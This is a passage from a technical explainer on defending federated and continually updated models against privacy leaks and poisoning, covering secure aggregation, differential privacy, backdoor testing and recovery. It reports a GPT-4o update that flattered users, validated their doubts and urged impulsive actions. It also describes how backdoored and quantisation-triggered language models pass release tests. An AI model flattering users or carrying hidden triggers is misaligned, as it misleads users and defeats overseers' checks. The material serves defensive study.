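4. The remaining clients check that they have the same list of who is still taking part.
5. They send the shares that the server needs to remove the leftover masks.

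Without the check in step 4, a dishonest server could tell some clients that C had dropped out and others that it had stayed, and so remove both kinds of mask. Clients also stop if too few others remain.

### What secure aggregation leaves exposed

The server still learns the exact total of the clients' updates, which sometimes reveals part of a single client's update. For example, if a language model has separate input parameters for each word, the total shows one client's exact update values for any word that nobody else in the round used.

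Very small groups offer little protection. If only A and B took part, A could subtract its own 5 from the total of 12 and learn that B holds 7. According to Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, practical systems need at least 100 to 10,000 clients per total, depending on the application. But a minimum group size doesn't protect a client if the server chooses the participants, because the server can fill the other 99 of 100 places with fake clients whose updates it knows. The server could also run one round with A, B and C and another with only A and B, then subtract 12 from 21 to get C's 9, as long as A and B sent the same updates both times.

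A dishonest server can even isolate one client's update when the other clients are honest. It sends the target a working model and sends everyone else a version whose units are all switched off. The others compute updates of zero, so the total equals the target's update. Bell and colleagues assume in their security proofs that the server sends every client the same model, but they point out that clients can check this before continuing by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received.

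In Google's white paper on its keyboard, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) claim only that secure aggregation hides individual updates if the server and enough of the participants follow the protocol and the key exchange works correctly. This protects users from curious staff or an intruder who copies what the server receives. It protects them much less from a company determined to read their data, especially if that company also writes the software on their phones.

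Newer protocols can also contain mistakes. MicroSecAgg, published in 2024, reduces communication by setting up a secret once and reusing it over many rounds. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (2024) describes a flaw that undermines MicroSecAgg's privacy. Most operators should accept a slower protocol if cryptographers have had years to examine it.

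None of this stops a client from using the total to infer information about other clients, as in Shrikanth and colleagues' attack. Better masks wouldn't help, because clients are supposed to receive the total. To protect clients from one another, the operator has to change the total.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does this with random noise. It requires that every possible result be almost as likely without any one person's data as with it. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, give the standard definition:

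$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the training procedure, and $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data. $S$ is any set of results, such as all models that complete "my number is" with a particular phone number. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases outside the limit that $\varepsilon$ sets. In Google's keyboard models, $\delta$ is $10^{-10}$.

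Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person's messages were in the training data. The table shows the most that the attacker's confidence could rise after seeing the model, ignoring $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in any probability | Confidence after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | At most 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 times | At most 36% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | At most 99.6% |

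Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, call $\varepsilon = 1$ strong and $\varepsilon = 10$ reasonable. The mathematical guarantee at $\varepsilon = 10$ rules out very little by itself. But it is a worst-case limit, and they cite research suggesting that real models may leak less than it allows. An operator who chooses a value near 10 therefore relies partly on empirical tests as well as the mathematics.

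The definition also depends on what counts as one person's data. Protecting each message separately would be too weak for a keyboard, because someone may type the same address many times, so Google protects everything on one device together. For a group of hospitals, protecting each patient's record would hide any single patient, but it wouldn't hide the fact that one hospital treats many people with a certain disease.

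### Clipping, noise and DP-FTRL

Each phone first clips its update to a maximum length $C$, because no amount of noise can hide a person whose update could be any size. The server then adds random noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every parameter of the summed updates, where $z$ is the noise multiplier.

The noise in the average shrinks as more participants join a round. With $z = 7$ and 6,500 phones, it is 7/6,500, or about 0.001 times the clipping limit. With ten companies it would be 0.7 times the limit, 650 times as much, and would obscure most of the useful information in their updates. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, compared rounds of 500 phones at $z = 0.54$ with rounds of 6,500 at $z = 7$, which have about the same noise in the average. The larger rounds gave much stronger privacy, with similar or slightly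 better accuracy.

They also tried setting the clipping limit automatically from the typical length of an update. This reduced tuning, but a German model trained this way made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They fixed the limit in advance for the final models.

Older methods got strong privacy guarantees by choosing clients uniformly at random. That isn't possible with phones, which are available only when charging and on Wi-Fi. Google instead uses DP-FTRL (Differentially Private Follow-the-Regularized-Leader), which limits how often a phone takes part and arranges the noise so that it builds up slowly.

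In the simplest case, the model after $t$ rounds is the starting model plus the total of all updates. If the server adds fresh noise in every round, the typical error after 2,000 rounds is $\sqrt{2000}$, or about 45, times the noise from one round. The original version of DP-FTRL adds noise to blocks of rounds instead. After seven rounds, the total consists of rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so it contains three pieces of noise instead of seven. Over 2,000 rounds, the total never contains more than ten pieces of noise.

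Each update now belongs to as many as 11 overlapping blocks, so every piece of noise must be $\sqrt{11}$ times as large to give the same privacy. If each phone takes part once, the error is still about $\sqrt{10 \times 11} \approx 10$ times the original noise. Later versions use more efficient patterns, in which the noise from one round partly cancels noise from earlier rounds. McMahan and colleagues' version needs extra memory equal to about four copies of the model, while an earlier version with similar accuracy typically needs hundreds of copies.

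A timer on each phone limits how often it takes part in training. In Xu and colleagues' 2023 tests, phones had to wait between two and six days before taking part again.

### Privacy levels in Google's keyboard

Google released its first keyboard model with a formal differential privacy guarantee in 2022, for Spanish in Spain, with $\varepsilon = 8.9$. By February 2024 it had more than 30 such models, with $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69. By May 2025 it had replaced every keyboard language model trained by federated learning without differential privacy.

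The table compares earlier forms of DP-FTRL with the 2024 method. Accuracy is the share of next words the model predicted correctly on phones not used in training.

| Language and country | Phones | Earlier method | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 13.8% at $\varepsilon = 1.32$ | 13.9% at $\varepsilon = 1.25$ |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 8.9 million | 5.8% at $\varepsilon = 9.29$ | 5.9% at $\varepsilon = 3.93$ |
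| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 14.1% at $\varepsilon = 4.82$ | 14.0% at $\varepsilon = 3.46$ |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 13.6% at $\varepsilon = 11.27$ | 13.8% at $\varepsilon = 10.19$ |

Brazil has the strongest privacy guarantee because it has the most phones. With 6,500 phones per round, its 16.6 million phones are enough for about 2,550 rounds before any phone has to take part twice, while Portugal's 830,000 are enough for only 127. To get $\varepsilon$ below 1 in Brazil, Google raised the number of phones per round to over 12,000 and let each one take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Other factors matter too, since the Spanish model Google released in Mexico has an $\varepsilon$ of 11.58 even though Mexico has about ten million phones.

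Live tests by Xu and colleagues suggest that users barely noticed when private models replaced non-private neural networks. In US English, users chose the suggestions 0.39% less often, although accuracy rose by 0.11%. In Brazil, both figures rose slightly. However, the private models were first trained on public web text, which may have made up for accuracy lost to the noise. The loss of accuracy is clearer in a simulation with a fixed training set-up, where strengthening the guarantee from $\varepsilon = 8$ to $\varepsilon = 2$ lowered accuracy from 24.8% to 23.1% on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow.

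Each published value covers one device and one model. The guarantee is weaker for someone who has two phones or whose typing trains several models or several releases of the same one. In the simplest accounting the values add up, so five releases at $\varepsilon = 2$ combine to 10. More careful accounting can lower this figure, but the guarantee still weakens as a model keeps learning from the same people.

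The guarantee also requires the server to add the noise. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes Google's keyboard training as using a "trusted server". By 2023, Google had added secure aggregation to only two of its more than 20 private language models, and found that it made training notably slower. For the others, users relied on access controls and Google's policy of combining updates immediately without logging them.

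Phones can instead add the noise themselves before masking their updates, so that the server sees only a noisy total. To produce total noise of $7C$ in a round of 6,500 phones, each phone would add about $0.09C$. If a fifth of the phones were dishonest and added no noise, the total noise would fall by only about 11%.

### A weak guarantee against poisoning

The definition of differential privacy doesn't require the person whose data changes to be honest. If one poisoner joins the training, the probability of any outcome, including a successful backdoor, can rise by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Adding more poisoners one at a time multiplies these factors, so for $k$ poisoners the limit is

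$$\Pr[\text{backdoor with } k \text{ poisoners}] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{backdoor with none}]$$

ignoring $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and three poisoners, the factor is about 20. If the backdoor would have appeared by chance in one training run in 1,000, they could raise that to at most 2%.

With seven poisoners, the factor is 1,097 and the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. At $\varepsilon = 4$, two poisoners are enough to push the limit past 100%. The limit is therefore useless against an attacker with hundreds of fake accounts. Clipping and noise may still weaken such an attack in practice, but the operator would have to test that by experiment.

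Even the guarantee against a few poisoners assumes that the system clips their updates. In Google's published method, the phone does the clipping, and a hacked phone can skip it. Honest users keep their privacy because their updates are still clipped, but the hacked phone's effect on the model is no longer limited. A server that sees each update can clip it again, but secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server.

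### Hiding updates or inspecting them

In the three-client example, suppose C adds 500 to its message. The server gets a total of 521, which is obviously wrong, but it can't identify which client was responsible. A smaller change to a real model might not look wrong. Krum, the median and FLTrust can't be used here, because they all require access to individual updates.

An operator can give up some privacy to limit poisoning by running secure aggregation within small groups and comparing the groups' totals. With 1,000 clients in 50 equal groups, one attacker can corrupt only one total, which the server can discard. But each honest update is then hidden among 20 updates instead of 1,000, and discarding the corrupted total also discards the updates of 19 honest clients.

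Google instead checks the sender. According to Zhang and colleagues' white paper, each keyboard request carries a token that the server uses to verify the client's integrity, which helps it detect botnets. This should make fake clients harder to deploy, but it doesn't verify that a genuine phone trained on text that hasn't been poisoned.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show that its update is within a limit without revealing anything else about it. The client first makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: nobody else can read the value inside, and the client can't change it later. A common kind of commitment to a value $v$ is $g^v h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a secret random number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values:

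$$g^{v_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{v_2}h^{r_2} = g^{v_1+v_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

This lets the server check that the total it receives matches the envelopes. To prove that a value is small, the client can show that the value consists of, say, four binary digits, each 0 or 1. Four binary digits can represent only numbers from 0 to 15, so a client can't pass the test with a value of 500.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) builds such a system on top of secure aggregation. Each client must send a commitment for every parameter, so its messages are very large. In ACORN, Bell and colleagues' system, a client commits to its entire update in 256 bits. The table gives their figures for a round with 1,000 clients and a model with 262,144 parameters, where up to 5% of clients cheat and up to 5% drop out.

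| System | Data per client | If a client exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 705 KB | The server can see it |
| Secure aggregation alone | 1,030 KB | The server can't tell |
| RoFL | Over 51,000 KB | The round fails |
| ACORN-detect | 1,032 KB | The round fails |
| ACORN-robust | 1,350 KB | The server removes that client's update |

If a single malicious client can make a training round fail, an attacker can use this to block training. In the earlier example with 3,550 malicious phones among 35.5 million, 48% of rounds included at least one of them, so those phones could block almost half of the training. ACORN-robust avoids this, but its data per client rises to 14 MB if a third of the clients cheat and a third drop out. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reports that ACORN-robust also takes 9 to 13 rounds of messages for 1,000 clients. The paper's own system takes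 three, but each client does about 1.6 times as much computation. That system protects privacy only from a server that follows the protocol, and its tests assumed that at most 5% of clients were malicious.

Computation is a bigger obstacle than data. An ACORN-detect client took just under 80 seconds on a laptop to prove that each of 250,000 parameters was within a limit. Google's larger keyboard models have 6.4 million parameters, so at the same rate a proof would take about 34 minutes, probably longer on a phone. A phone that takes part once or twice while charging overnight could manage this, but every round would be much slower.

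*LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) reported a method that produced a proof for a CIFAR-10 model in 0.02 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for RoFL and 78.7 for ACORN. However, cryptographers who examined it in 2026 found that its proofs neither keep the update secret nor prevent a client from proving a false statement, so the comparison doesn't show how long a secure system would take.

An operator who adopts proofs has to decide whether to limit each parameter or the update's total length. The ACORN figures above are for a limit on each parameter. If all 262,144 parameters of a model are at the limit $b$, the update's total length is $512b$, so a limit on total length is much stricter for an attacker who changes every parameter slightly. The server also has to choose the limit without seeing any updates. Lycklama and colleagues suggest asking clients to report the lengths of their updates and setting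 the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients could lie, but the median stays reasonable as long as fewer than half do.

A valid proof shows only that an update is small. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, an attacker who took part in every round could still slowly plant a backdoor on rare inputs, as can also happen with ordinary clipping.

### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave lets the server inspect updates without letting its operator read them. The processor signs a statement identifying the program running inside the enclave, and the phone, or the service that holds its decryption key, checks that statement before releasing any data. The program can then read individual updates, clip them and apply any combining rule, even one that would be far too slow with zero-knowledge proofs. It can also add the noise for differential privacy, so users no longer have to trust the operator to do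 so.

Google has moved toward using trusted hardware. A 2023 white paper by Zhang and colleagues described it as a future possibility. Sun and Sun (2024), in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, reported using it to discover new words for the keyboard. The system that Daly and colleagues described in 2026 does all the training in enclaves.

With an enclave, a flaw in the processor or the enclave's program could expose every update at once, whereas with secure aggregation an intruder on the server still sees only totals. An operator can reduce the risk by having clients send the enclave updates rather than raw examples, and by deleting each update as soon as the program has used it.

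For a small consortium, an enclave is probably more practical than proofs, because the members can agree on the program, inspect its code and confirm that the server is running it. They still need to decide how much noise to add, since an enclave hides the training process but doesn't limit what others can infer from the finished model. With only ten members, enough noise to hide a whole company's contribution would probably ruin the model. Protecting individual records is more realistic, but each company must then accept that the others may learn something about its data as a whole.

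## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an updated model

Feedback filters, rules for combining updates, and enclaves can all let some poisoning through. The operator therefore has to test each updated model before release and be able to withdraw it afterwards.

### The release procedure

A cautious operator takes these steps:

1. Stop training and save the candidate, with a hash that identifies its exact parameters.
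2. Give the candidate and the last trusted version the same prompts, and read the answers that differ.
3. Run a fixed set of tests that stays the same from release to release.
4. Write new tests on the subjects that received the most new training data.
5. Release the candidate to a small share of users.
6. Extend the release in stages, keep watching, and keep the old version ready to run.

Freezing matters because a test result applies only to the model tested. Even a second training run on the same data can produce a different model, as the *SilentCall* experiments showed. The operator should also test the model in the format that users will run. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks and defences (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), warns that an attacker can build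 a language model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation.

Comparing the old and updated models' answers on each test example can reveal changes that barely affect accuracy. Suppose a test set of 10,000 photos includes ten green cars, and a backdoor makes the updated model label all ten as birds. Accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But if the two models disagree on 60 photos, a person can look through them all and will probably notice that ten are green cars.

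The operator should also compare the candidate with a much older version. A loss of half a point per release may never stand out, but 20 such releases add up to a loss of ten points. With a five-hour release cycle like Cursor's, 20 releases take about four days.

Fixed tests show whether the model still does its job, but they can miss changes in subjects they don't cover, such as the insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiments. Many recent ratings concerned network code, so a test of network code written for that release could have caught the change. New tests should include both open questions and two-choice questions, since the false facts in that study appeared mostly in two-choice answers.

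A release to a small share of users can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. If 10,000 users have one conversation each per day and a fault affects one conversation in 5,000, it will appear about twice a day. Somebody still has to recognise and report the fault, and an attacker who has planted a backdoor can wait for the full release before using it.

### Why a backdoor passes accuracy tests

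Suppose the trigger is three words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, which gives a trillion possible triggers. A test with 10,000 questions of about 50 words each contains roughly 500,000 three-word sequences, so the chance that it includes the trigger is about one in two million. The backdoored model can behave like a clean one on every other input, and so have the same accuracy on the test.

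Attacks that ruin overall accuracy are much easier to find. Vassilev and colleagues think standard performance measures can usually detect them, but would rather stop them before training ends.

An operator can try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger by searching for a small change to the input that reliably produces the wrong answer. This generally assumes a fixed pattern, such as a patch in one corner of a photo, so it may miss a backdoor that responds to a subject or a style. Another method trains a second classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones, but Vassilev and colleagues note that this requires training thousands of example models. They also cite a result that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without some assumption about the attack. A scan that finds nothing therefore rules out only the kinds of backdoor it was designed to find.

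### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An updated model can pass its release tests and still behave badly, even when no one has attacked it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

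The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing training rewards. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

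OpenAI called this an early assessment. Its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post includes an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

Before the release, the model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour and of skills such as maths and coding. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and decided to release the update.

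| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
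| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first statement, according to VentureBeat (2025) |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer account |

The A/B test was weak evidence because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. An operator needs at least one measure that is not used in training, such as expert judgements of whether the advice was good. The combined model also needs its own tests, even if each part did well separately. Sanderson and colleagues found a similar problem with poisoned data, where two datasets that did little harm separately restored a backdoor when combined.

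OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. These changes address the fault it had just found, and they should also make it easier for a tester who correctly suspects a problem, but can't yet describe it precisely, to stop the next release.

The withdrawal went fairly well, since a change to the system prompt reduced the harm within hours and the old version was available. But OpenAI needed two days of monitoring before it acted, and a system that retrains every five hours would have produced nine more versions in that time. An operator that retrains this often should pause training as soon as a serious doubt arises, or it may have to withdraw all of those versions. Complaints from ordinary users also alerted OpenAI, but a backdoor that only the attacker triggers would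 produce none.

### Restoring a snapshot

The quickest way to recover is to restore an earlier snapshot (a saved copy of the model), which works if the operator knows when the trouble began. OpenAI was able to trace its problem to a particular release, but a poisoner may have been active for weeks. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that in federated learning, an operator who doesn't know which round the attack started in may have no snapshot they can trust.

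Restoring a snapshot also discards everything the model has since learned from honest users. If the poisoned ratings are still in the log, the model will learn from them again in the next training run. If people asked the company to delete their data after the snapshot was taken, restoring it brings back that data's influence on the model.

### Retraining without the suspects

To keep what the model learned from honest participants, the operator can restore the last snapshot saved before any suspect first contributed, then repeat the later training without the suspects. If the only suspect is a phone that first took part 600 rounds ago, repeating those rounds would take about eight days at the pace of Google's earlier keyboard training.

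The saving disappears when there are many suspects. If almost half the rounds include a malicious phone, as in the earlier example of a large phone network, the last clean snapshot will probably be from the first few rounds. The operator then has to start again, and the phones must repeat all the computing and communication.

### Estimating the updates instead

FedRecover reduces the work for clients by having the server estimate most of the updates they would send in a second training run. During the original training, the server stores every version of the model and every client's update. After it identifies the malicious clients, it starts a new model without them and estimates each remaining client's gradient as

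$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w)$$

Here $\bar w$ and $\bar g$ are the parameters and the client's gradient in the original round, and $\hat w$ is the recovering model. $H$ measures how quickly the client's gradient changes as the parameters change.

Suppose a client's loss is lowest when a single parameter $w$ is 2, and its gradient is $w - 2$. During the poisoned training, $w$ was 5, so the client sent 3. During recovery, $w$ is 1, and reusing the stored 3 would push it further below 2. The gradient changes by 1 for each change of 1 in $w$, so $H$ is 1 and the estimate is 3 + 1 × (1 − 5) = −1. This is the gradient the client would send, and it pushes $w$ up towards 2.

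In a neural network, $H$ is an enormous table of numbers that changes during training. The server approximates its effect by comparing how the gradients and parameters changed in rounds where clients computed their updates. By default, clients compute their updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that and the last five, which makes 222 of 2,000 rounds, or 11%. A client also computes its update whenever the estimated one contains an unusually large value.

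Cao and colleagues tested this recovery method on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, and used the trimmed mean to combine client updates. Before recovery, the backdoor worked every time. Afterward, it worked 1% of the time and the model misclassified 7% of ordinary digits, both the same as after full retraining. On average, recovery required 88% less work from clients than full retraining. Reusing the old updates without correcting them produced a model little better than guessing.

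The method also matched full retraining when some malicious clients went undetected, except under FedAvg when at least 40% of them did. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data was simpler, but it needed about 1,000 examples to do as well, and did much worse when those examples had a different mix of digits from the clients' data.

The models were small, and every client took part in every round. The mathematical guarantee assumes a simpler training problem than that of a neural network. The method suits a consortium better than a phone network, where a device may take part only once and leave the server too little history to estimate much about it.

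Storage is another drawback. Cao and colleagues estimate that a small image classifier would need about 100 TB if a million clients each took part 100 times. For a keyboard model with 6.4 million parameters, storing updates from 6,500 phones in each of 3,000 rounds would take about 500 TB at four bytes per parameter.

Newer methods store less. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) uses only the clients' parameters from the last round before recovery to decide which of the model's connections to disable, so it may have nothing to compare for a client that attacked earlier and then left. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short window of malicious clients' updates and uses a substitute dataset to calculate changes that cancel them. Honest clients then fine-tune the resulting model. In tests on three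 standard datasets, this reduced attack success to near zero in far fewer rounds than retraining.

### Logs and secure aggregation

All three of these methods need individual clients' updates or parameters, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

| Log | Use in recovery | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshots | Restoring an earlier version | Still available |
| Which clients joined each round | Finding the last snapshot before a suspect took part | Still available |
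| Each client's update | Identifying attackers; FedRecover and similar methods | Not available |
| Total update for each round or group | Leaving out a whole round or group | Available, but removes honest clients' work too |

An operator that uses secure aggregation can therefore still restore a snapshot and retrain without suspected clients, but it has to identify them another way, such as by looking for signs that several clients run on one computer. Even without secure aggregation, storing updates creates a privacy risk, because a gradient inversion attack needs them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who reaches the server after training could exploit the stored history. Google's policy of combining keyboard updates immediately without logging them avoids that risk but rules out FedRecover.

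For a model trained on ratings, the operator needs the prompts, answers and ratings in each batch, with a code for the account that supplied them. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack discovered in use back to the training examples responsible. It can't work if the operator has deleted those examples. An operator that removes user IDs could replace them with random codes and keep the key separately for a limited time, although this protects privacy less than removing the link completely.

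### What NIST and EU law ask for

NIST's guide is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It recommends adversarial testing before release, but warns that organisations may need further measures because most defences haven't been proven to work. One such measure is to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its outputs can do, for example by reviewing a coding assistant's code before running it.

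Besides Gmail's spam filter and the less certain case of Tay, the guide links continuous updating to an attack on VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. Attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which led to that family being misclassified.

In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will impose legal duties only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning. Backup plans are only one way a provider may make a system robust, so the article doesn't explicitly require providers to be able to restore an old version.

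The article uses "model poisoning" for attacks on pre-trained components. A malicious update from a federated client doesn't quite fit that description, but the general duty to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system probably covers it. It is less clear whether a user with a valid account who submits false ratings counts as "unauthorised".

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Freshfields. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as reasons for the postponement.

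The amendment also created a second way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system counts as compliant with that part if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain of that act's conditions. This exception mentions only cybersecurity, so a provider would still have to deal with feedback loops.

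### Checklist for an auditor

1. Choose a version now in use and check that its hash matches the one in the test report.
2. Ask for the answers that changed since the previous release and since a much older version, and find out who read them.
3. Have a security team plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, and see whether the release tests find it.
4. Identify which measures in the A/B test also serve as training rewards.
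5. Find out who can stop a release, and read the record of the last time a tester raised doubts.
6. Time a full return to the previous version in a drill.
7. Pick a contributor at random and ask which versions their data influenced, and how the operator would retrain without them.
8. In a federated system, check whether the server stores individual updates, who can read them and when it deletes them.
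9. In the EU, ask whether the system is high-risk and which of the two deadlines applies.
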